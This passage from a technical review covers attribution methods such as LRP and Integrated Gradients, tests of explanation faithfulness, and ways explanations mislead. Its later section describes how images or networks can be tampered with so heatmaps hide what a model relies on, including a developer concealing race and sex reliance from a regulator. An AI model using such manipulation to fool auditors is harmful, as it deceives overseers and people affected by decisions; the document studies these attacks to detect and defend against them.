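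| Method | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | ViT-B-16, images | Mixtral 8x7b, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP leads in every column, but its softmax rule is not always the reason. On images, the rules of Ali and colleagues reached 6.06 once they too used LRP-gamma. On Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, matched the whole annotated answer better than AttnLRP (an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72). The implementation can also affect the comparison. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early code for the rules of Ali and colleagues left out the LRP rule for the nonlinear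 functions in feed-forward layers.

Researchers still disagree about which rules to use. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls the attribution of token positions the "missing ingredient", and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where LRP's results differ from those of leaving out one token at a time.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new type of layer has so far required new LRP code. The AttnLRP software supports a short list of model families, including Llama, Qwen and BERT, and needs an adapted copy of each. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) propose DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication. Training software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP propagates relevance backwards through the same graph.

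The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP postpones this calculation with a placeholder called a promise. It continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the postponed steps.

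DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, an attention-free language model. On VGG, it scored 1.77 on the gap between removal curves, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation. The token it rated most relevant was in the correct answer for 93.70 per cent of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per cent with Flan-T5-large.

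High coverage means that nearly every operation has a rule, but the rule may not be a good one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute size. In Bach and colleagues' counterexample, this same division gave positive relevance to an opposing input. Transformers contain many additions, since every skip connection is one.

### Neurons and circuits

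The backward pass also assigns a relevance to every neuron between the output and the input. Achtibat and colleagues examined these relevances in Phi-1.5, a small language model that continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, also responded strongly to sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron connected with sweets, the model placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron for dryness produced "desert". These interventions show that the neurons can influence the answer, but a few chosen examples can't show how often such neurons can be found from their relevance.

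Researchers who look for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, often use activation patching. They run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient, so one backward pass covers all components. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces that gradient with a factor from LRP to avoid the noise of gradients in deep networks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites RelP and proposes a competing method for attributing behaviour to components efficiently.

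*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a learned attribution method and also compares older methods on tasks such as grammar and arithmetic. Methods score higher when the components they select preserve more of the model's performance. For whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, Integrated Gradients beat AttnLRP on all ten tasks, mostly by small margins. Gradient times input scored only 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks at this level, while AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. When the feed-forward layers were broken down into single neurons, AttnLRP beat Integrated Gradients on all eight tasks, for example by 1.97 to 1.30 on one grammar test.

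### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Patching needs a matched pair of prompts, which is hard to construct for errors that a model makes in ordinary use. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare two possible next tokens for the same prompt. They take the first token at which the model's answer goes wrong, find an alternative that would have corrected it, and use AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' scores. Evidence that supports both tokens equally cancels, as it does with the log-odds for image classifiers.

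They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Average input, in tokens | Failures | Share with a clear pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks for agents | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

LRP's speed matters most for long inputs. Removing one token at a time from an average GAIA2 input would require more than 12,000 runs of the model, while the memory-saving version of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Tan and colleagues also extended AttnLRP to trace how relevance flows between the hidden states of successive layers.

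The last column shows the main limitation. Only about 196 of the 926 failures qualified, because a failure counted only if changing a single token led the model back to a correct answer and the wrong token's score was higher by more than 1, which makes that token about 2.7 times as probable. Many of the others may have no single decisive token, for example because the model could not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues conclude that attribution was informative for only some failures, even among the selected cases. Attribution also requires someone to know the correct answer already, so it can help a developer analyse an error but does not warn a user of one.

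### Relevance as a target

Models that accept images or sound sometimes describe things that are not there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, found with AttnLRP that text tokens got most of the relevance in such models, and that the imbalance tended to be greatest when the answer was wrong. Their method, confusingly also called LIME, tries to correct this by adjusting the keys and values before each new token so that image or audio tokens gain relevance, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It then discards the adjustments. The model's weights never change, but the method has to differentiate through the LRP calculation, which adds computation at every token.

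On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.83 to 87.89 per cent. The best competing method that also needs no training reached 87 per cent. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2 to 72 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious captions. With MemVR, a competing method, 46.6 per cent of captions mentioned an absent object, but they included 80.8 per cent of the real objects. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 25.6 to 21.2 per cent, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly.

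These results are stronger evidence that the intervention is useful than that the relevances are faithful, because making the image more influential could help even if LRP measured its influence only roughly. In addition, once a system optimises relevance directly, a heatmap concentrated on the image is no longer independent evidence that the model is using the image well.

### Explaining a long answer

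A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token has its own score and heatmap. When Mixtral answered questions in full sentences, Achtibat and colleagues added up the heatmaps of the tokens that contained the correct answer. This works for a name or a number, but in a long answer, a sentence of the source text might get a relevance of +2 for one statement and −2 for another. These would sum to zero, making the sentence look irrelevant.

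Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was given an article about Mount Everest and had begun its answer with "the 1922 expedition reached 8,". The next token was "3", and an attribution for it covers the article, the question and the unfinished answer. When a model generates pages of reasoning before its final answer, most of the answer's relevance may go to the last few lines of that reasoning. A user who wants to trace the answer back to the original documents then has to explain those lines as well.

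*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) offers an alternative to LRP for attributing text to its sources or to the model's earlier reasoning. The method learns how to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. The paper reports results comparable to those of methods that need much more computation.

Attribution to input tokens can therefore help to explain why a model preferred one next token to another, given everything before it. It cannot show that removing a passage would have changed the model's conclusion, because the model might have reached the same conclusion in another way. It also cannot locate knowledge that the prompt does not contain, because it assigns relevance only to the prompt's words. When Phi-1.5 answers "Arctic", for example, the prompt mentions the ice bear, but the model learned where it lives during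 training. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the weights, so that inputs, weights and biases share the relevance, and uses the result to guide further training.

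## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels, but they can't test a heatmap this way because nobody has a correct heatmap to compare it with.

Looking at examples isn't enough to tell whether a heatmap is faithful. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a bird and the heatmap highlights the background. Either the network relies on the background and the heatmap is faithful, or the network relies on the bird and the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird is just as ambiguous, because some methods highlight the most conspicuous object regardless of what the network relies on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of evaluation methods, describes this ambiguity. Researchers avoid it by changing the input, the network or the task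 in a way that should have a predictable effect if the heatmap is faithful.

### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping is a widely used test that removes features in order of relevance:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of an image by their relevance.
2. Remove the most relevant one by replacing it with a neutral value, and record the network's score.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
4. Plot the scores as a curve and average the curves over many images.

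An explanation is more faithful the faster the model's score falls when the features it ranks as most relevant are removed first. Suppose an image has three patches and a score of 10. Removing the patches in one method's order gives the scores 10, 4, 3, 0, and removing them in another's gives 10, 8, 5, 0. The area under each curve is the sum of the averages of neighbouring scores, which is 7 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 12 for the first method and 9 + 6.5 + 2.5 = 18 for the second, so the first does better. Researchers usually compare these results with a random order. Some also remove the least relevant features first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible.

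Pixel-flipping depends only on how an explanation ranks the features. The two-input network from the earlier sections has a score of 5 at (2, 1). For this input, occlusion gives the relevances (4, −1), Shapley values give (5, 0), and LRP-0 gives (6, −1). All three rank x1 first, so they produce the same curve of 5, 1, 0.

Other metrics compare the amounts as well. One of them, Faithfulness Estimate, changes features and checks whether the relevances match the resulting changes in the prediction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses it on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement. A metric called infidelity is stricter, since the relevances have to predict the size of each change. For the small network, the result depends on which features the tester removes:

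| Removed | Actual fall in the score | Occlusion predicts | Shapley values predict | LRP-0 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| x2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature because it calculates relevance by removing single features. Shapley values and LRP-0 correctly predict the effect of removing both features because their relevances add up to the score. The tester's choice of removals therefore partly determines which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an extreme case, a metric that checks for completeness, a property that methods such as Integrated Gradients satisfy automatically.

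In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues used pixel-flipping to compare occlusion, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All three did much better than flipping pixels in random order. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's more explicit structure, with standard pooling layers.

With Integrated Gradients, the score fell by far the most steeply at first, but then levelled off. In one example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog lost most of its score after 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, although the dog looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and removing them had in effect created an adversarial example. With occlusion and LRP, the score kept falling until the evidence for the class had disappeared.

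Samek and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients does not identify the whole pattern that the network recognises. But the network's score did depend on those few pixels, so the method correctly showed what the score was sensitive to. A test that stopped after the first 10 per cent would have ranked Integrated Gradients first. The full curve is therefore more informative than a single number, and looking at some of the altered images also helps.

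### Unnatural images and retraining

A more general objection is that deleting pixels produces images unlike any the network saw in training. The score may then fall because the image is strange rather than because important information is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

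One answer, as with occlusion, is to fill the gaps with more natural content. Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the image. Hooker and colleagues instead proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the most relevant pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
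3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

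Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of food and bird photographs, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels. They did not test LRP. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random choice of pixels on every dataset, and no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad did no better than random either, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging did far better.

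Squaring the values without averaging brought the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring moves a pixel with a large negative value from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the test ranked negative values.

Another basic limitation of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one being explained. For the horse classifier that relied on a watermark, ROAR would remove the watermark from all the images and train a new network, which would learn to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy would hardly fall, so a faithful heatmap would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking and recommend removing pixels at several levels, so that accuracy drops once all the redundant features are gone. The method also takes a lot of computation. Including a related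 test that keeps the most relevant pixels instead of removing them, their experiments required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each, or 2,700 networks.

The shape of the gaps causes another problem. If a heatmap outlines a dog precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the information in the shape of the gaps strongly affects the test results. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the outline of each gap harder to detect by filling it with a noisy weighted average of the surrounding pixels. ROAD needs no retraining and reduces the computation by up to 99 per cent.

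However, blurring a heatmap can improve its result in both tests, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so can't add any information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps before running the tests. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's heatmaps raised that method to the level of the best methods in ROAR.

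Song and colleagues explain this by the shape of the removed areas. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using any heatmap. Retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent accurate when the pixels formed a single rectangle. The neighbours of a scattered pixel largely reveal what it showed, while a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. Blurring a heatmap groups the removed pixels into blocks, so methods with smooth heatmaps have an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

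### Randomising the network

A heatmap can be faithful to a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They illustrate the idea with the linear score w1·x1 + w2·x2, where the explanation is the gradient (w1, w2) and so changes with the weights. For a deep network, they replace the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output to the input, and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it reveals little about what the network learned.

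*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test, which compares the original network with one trained on the same images but with shuffled labels. Both tests need a measure of how similar two heatmaps are. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their average, their variation and how closely they vary together. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM fail because their heatmaps hardly depend on the trained weights.

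LRP also did badly on the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). For the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, this agrees with the proof by Sixt and colleagues that information from the upper layers gets lost on the way down. But Binder and colleagues, most of whom helped to develop LRP, argue that the test is biased. They also ran a removal test on three image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most relevant patches in each photograph with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is almost the opposite of the randomisation result.

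Their main explanation is that noise improves the score. Two unrelated patterns of noise have an SSIM close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore score extremely well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an advantage.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a lawn in the background, the lawn can't affect the score whatever weights the upper layers have, so it should have no relevance before or after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, their theorem implies that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total at most about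 3 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap hardly changed.

The point about noise is convincing because it doesn't depend on any assumption about LRP. The other arguments apply only while some trained layers or skip connections preserve part of the original calculation, so they are a much weaker defence of a heatmap that persists after every layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues' evidence for LRP also comes from a removal test, and they acknowledge that its results depend on how one alters the image. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the heatmap changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

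Whether a method passes can depend on the details of the test. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed when the comparison ignored the signs of the relevances but passed when it included them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task. It used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed this version because its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

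### Tasks with known answers

Another approach is to design a task in which the relevant part of the input is known. The experiment with LSTMs that added two numbers was a small example. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a much larger one for images in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They generated 10,000 pictures, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and used questions such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, the answer concerns a single object, so the heatmap should highlight that object. The network they explained answered 98.2 per cent of these questions correctly.

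They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. To calculate rank accuracy for an object that covers K pixels, they take the K most relevant pixels in the image and count what share of them lie on the object. If the object covers 10 pixels and 7 of the 10 most relevant pixels lie on it, rank accuracy is 0.7. The average mass accuracies for correctly answered questions were:

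| Method | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

Grad-CAM was among the worst. The test's advantage is that it alters neither the images nor the network. But it assumes that the network uses the target object to answer the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which a network can answer only by using the object. The results for the three best methods improved by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network used the target for the other questions too.

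However, the results show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tried different settings and reported the ones that worked best on the same questions. With a black baseline, the mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients was 0.27 instead of 0.71. The settings recommended by SmoothGrad's developers would have lowered its score by at least 0.10. LRP also needed the right rules, since LRP-epsilon did very poorly when applied to every layer. Someone who wants to explain a network for real photographs can't choose settings this way, because the correct explanations aren't known.

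The version of LRP that scored best on CLEVR-XAI used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 in all hidden layers. In Sixt and Landgraf's experiment, the heatmaps from this rule did not change with the chosen answer. A high score on CLEVR-XAI therefore doesn't show that a method can explain the choice of answer.

### How far the tests agree

The results for four common methods are hard to reconcile:

| Test | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop | LRP |
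|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing patches with a blurred copy (Binder and colleagues) | weak | weak | strong | strong |
| Randomising the weights (Binder and colleagues) | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | worse than random | worse than random | worse than random | not tested |
| CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy (Arras and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in networks, data and settings. But Binder and colleagues found opposite rankings within a single study, and Rong and colleagues report that different removal tests rank the same methods differently. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) responds to such inconsistencies with a benchmark that compares methods across many settings.

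The tests also measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses eight existing measures of faithfulness in a common mathematical form. Some require the relevances to predict how much the score changes, while others require only that disturbing the highlighted features changes the score. The paper concludes that the concept of faithfulness is not specific enough to decide between such criteria. Agreement on every metric is therefore unrealistic, even with perfect experiments.

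Software makes it easy to calculate many of these metrics. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, offered 27 in 2023, covering faithfulness, robustness, complexity and other properties. In 2025, Klein and colleagues used 20 metrics to benchmark attribution methods for images. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed or used metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed procedure for choosing among them. With so many available, a developer can nearly always find a few that favour a new method. A result is more credible if the developer chose the metrics before seeing the scores.

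### A minimum set of tests

No single test is sufficient, but some combinations cover each other's weaknesses. The following set is feasible for most image classifiers, provided that nobody has deliberately built the network to produce misleading explanations:

1. **Remove features in both directions.** Run pixel-flipping from the most relevant feature down and from the least relevant up, on the network and data that matter to the user. Use at least two ways of filling the gaps, such as inpainting and blurring, and report the full curves. If the ranking of the methods changes with the filling, the test hasn't established which is more faithful.
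2. **Include controls that don't use the network.** A random order and an edge detector show what a method could achieve without explaining anything. A blurred copy of each heatmap shows how much of the result depends on the shape of the removed areas.
3. **Check that the heatmap depends on the network and the class.** Randomise all the layers and compare the heatmaps with their signs included, then ask for an explanation of a different class. A heatmap that stays the same in either case can't explain why the network chose its answer. A larger change is not a better result, since noise also produces one.
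4. **Plant a feature with a known effect.** Add a small mark to the training images of one class and train a copy of the network on them. Confirm that the copy relies on the mark by adding it to images of other classes and seeing whether the prediction changes. The heatmaps should then highlight the mark.
5. **Choose the settings on separate images.** The propagation rules, baselines and noise levels should be fixed before the final test, because the results on CLEVR-XAI show how much tuning can improve a score.

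ROAR isn't in this set because it takes a lot of computation and because it measures how well a new network can do without the highlighted pixels. It is therefore more useful for finding which parts of a dataset carry information about the labels than for testing an explanation of a particular network.

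## How can an explanation mislead?

The tests in the previous section check whether a heatmap reflects what the network computes, on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the network or the image. Tampering can drastically change a heatmap while barely changing the predictions. Even a faithful heatmap can mislead readers who take it as evidence about the world, about the effect of changing a feature, or about inputs that nobody has explained.

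### Manipulated images

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that the heatmap changed and the prediction did not. The team included Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's developers. Starting from an image x, they searched for a slightly different image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + λ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

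Here h is the heatmap, h_target is the heatmap the attacker wants, g is the network's outputs, and λ balances the two terms. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values.

They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. These included LRP, with the alpha-beta rule at α = 1 and the rule for bounded inputs at the pixels. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that it received the heatmap of a photograph of a cat. The changes to the images were hardly visible, the predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Attacks on three other networks gave comparable results.

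With the score max(x1, x2), a small change in the input can completely change the explanation while the score stays the same. At (1, 0.99) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times input gives all the relevance to x1. At (0.99, 1) the score is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so x2 gets all the relevance. The two inputs lie on either side of a kink in the function, and a deep ReLU network has many kinks.

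Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Their defence is to compute the heatmap with a smooth version of the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/s) · log(1 + e^(s·z))

A smaller s makes the bend gentler. With s = 1, the gradient in the example is (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first input and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second, so the attack barely changes it. The possible change in the gradient's direction provably shrinks in proportion to s. The proof doesn't cover LRP, but smoothing also restored the original LRP heatmaps in experiments. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed heatmap directly, though this worked much less well. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes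 through the network. With either method, the heatmap no longer exactly describes the network that made the prediction, so its faithfulness needs a separate test.

### Manipulated models

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead of the image. They took trained image classifiers and continued the training with an extra penalty, which was high whenever the heatmaps differed from the ones they wanted. The table gives the share of test images on which they succeeded against LRP, by their own thresholds:

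| Aim of the manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the edge of the image | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Hide the pixels that were most relevant | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Swap the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" | about 95% | about 33% | 0% |

These manipulated networks lost 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. They also produced misleading heatmaps for images that were not used in the manipulation, whereas altering an image affects only that image's explanation.

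Heo and colleagues consider how a dishonest developer could mislead a regulator. They trained a network to predict people's income, and LRP showed that it relied heavily on race and sex. They then manipulated the network so that LRP gave these two features almost no relevance, while accuracy was essentially unchanged. A regulator who receives only the manipulated network has no original heatmap for comparison.

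A network's explanations can change while its predictions stay the same, because the data constrain the network only where there are data. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a developer can keep a function's values on the surface where the data lie and still choose its slopes freely in directions that lead off that surface. Suppose x1 encodes race, x2 encodes postcode, and the two are always equal in the data. The models x1, x2 and 100·x1 − 99·x2 then make identical predictions for everyone. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) respectively. A developer who switches from the first model to the second removes race from the explanation without changing any decision.

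Some manipulations are detectable. Heo and colleagues ran a form of pixel-flipping on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM heatmaps they had manipulated. Removing pixels in the order of the original heatmaps harmed the manipulated network about as much as the original one, which suggests that both relied on the same parts of the image. The manipulated heatmaps did worse than a random order, so an auditor who made that comparison would have noticed a problem. SmoothGrad was also harder to manipulate. Making it produce a convincing false heatmap lowered the network's top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among its five top predictions, by about 10 percentage points.

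No test of faithfulness would catch the postcode model, however, because its explanation is accurate. To find the discrimination, an auditor has to compare the decisions for different groups.

A developer may not need to tamper with anything to mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026) that explanation methods disagree, so a company that must justify a decision can present whichever explanation suits it. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the method and its settings in advance.

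### Features that only cancel noise

Haufe and colleagues are more concerned with how explanations can mislead without anyone being dishonest. In one of their examples, a disease raises blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this variation.

Let z be the rise in blood pressure caused by the disease, and let d be the difference between the normal value for the patient's age and the overall average. The model receives x1 = z + d, the patient's blood pressure relative to the average, and x2 = d, which follows from the patient's age. The best model is f = x1 − x2, because it returns exactly z. For a patient with z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the score is 1. LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of 3 and x2 a relevance of −2. Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give the same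 values, because the model is linear.

x2 carries no information about z. It improves the prediction only by cancelling the irrelevant part of x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A doctor might wrongly conclude from the −2 that this patient's age is evidence against the disease.

Another propagation rule doesn't solve the problem. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 gives (1, 0) for this patient, which looks right. For a younger patient with z = 1 and d = −2, the inputs are −1 and −2. The score is again 1, but the rule now gives (0, 1), which assigns all the relevance to the suppressor.

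A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative feature. Suppose the informative feature x1 contains noise with standard deviation s1, and the suppressor x2 is pure noise with standard deviation s2 and correlation c with the noise in x1. The best linear model then gives x2 a weight of −c · s1/s2 times that of x1. With c = 0.9 and s1 twice s2, x2 gets 1.8 times the weight of x1, with the opposite sign.

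Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property as a minimum requirement: a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. LRP, gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all fail it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) provides part of the mathematical analysis. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods also performed poorly on artificial data with known informative features. Faithfulness tests don't reveal the problem, because setting x2 to zero raises the score from 1 to 3, just as its relevance of −2 predicts. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help either, since this one is already linear.

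The usual reply is that the attribution only has to describe the model, not the world, and that it does so correctly. If a clerk enters the wrong age and x2 becomes 3 instead of 2, the score drops to 0 and the model misses the disease. A method that gave x2 no relevance would be little help to someone who needs to know how much depends on that entry.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but object that people want explanations for purposes that require knowledge of the data, such as judging whether a model is sound, discovering causes of disease or choosing treatments. They also question what "using" a feature means. Among patients with the same z, older ones have a higher x1 and a higher x2, so the score doesn't vary with age. In a hiring model, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex could likewise exploit that attribute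 or remove its influence from other features, and the attribution alone doesn't show which.

The reply is correct about what the numbers mean, but it rules out many of the ways people use them. The proposed requirement also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it, so a method that met the requirement could not mark either coin as important.

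Haufe and colleagues' remedy, called Pattern, measures how strongly each feature varies with the output of a fitted linear model. In the blood pressure example, the output is z, which doesn't vary with d, so x2 gets zero. Two extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, cover nonlinear models. These methods find informative features under stated conditions, but they would not help anyone notice the wrongly entered age. A user who wants to know both which features affect the output and which are informative needs an attribution and a separate check of how each feature relates to the target.

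### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Two models with a single input show why such conclusions are unsafe. Suppose x is an applicant's income in some unit, and the score decides on a loan:

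A(x) = x and B(x) = 3x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

Models A and B both return 1 when the income x is 1, and 0 at the baseline of x = 0. Any attribution that adds up to the difference between these outputs must therefore be 1 for both models. But if the income rises to 1.2, A's score rises to 1.2 and B's falls to 0.8. The attribution is correct for both models, but it doesn't show which way the score will move.

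Bilodeau and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a theorem. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as a rising and a falling score. Take the user's worst-case probability of recognising a rising score and add the worst-case probability of recognising a falling one. The sum is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem has three conditions:

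- The method is complete (here, relative to the average score over a set of baseline inputs) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviours.

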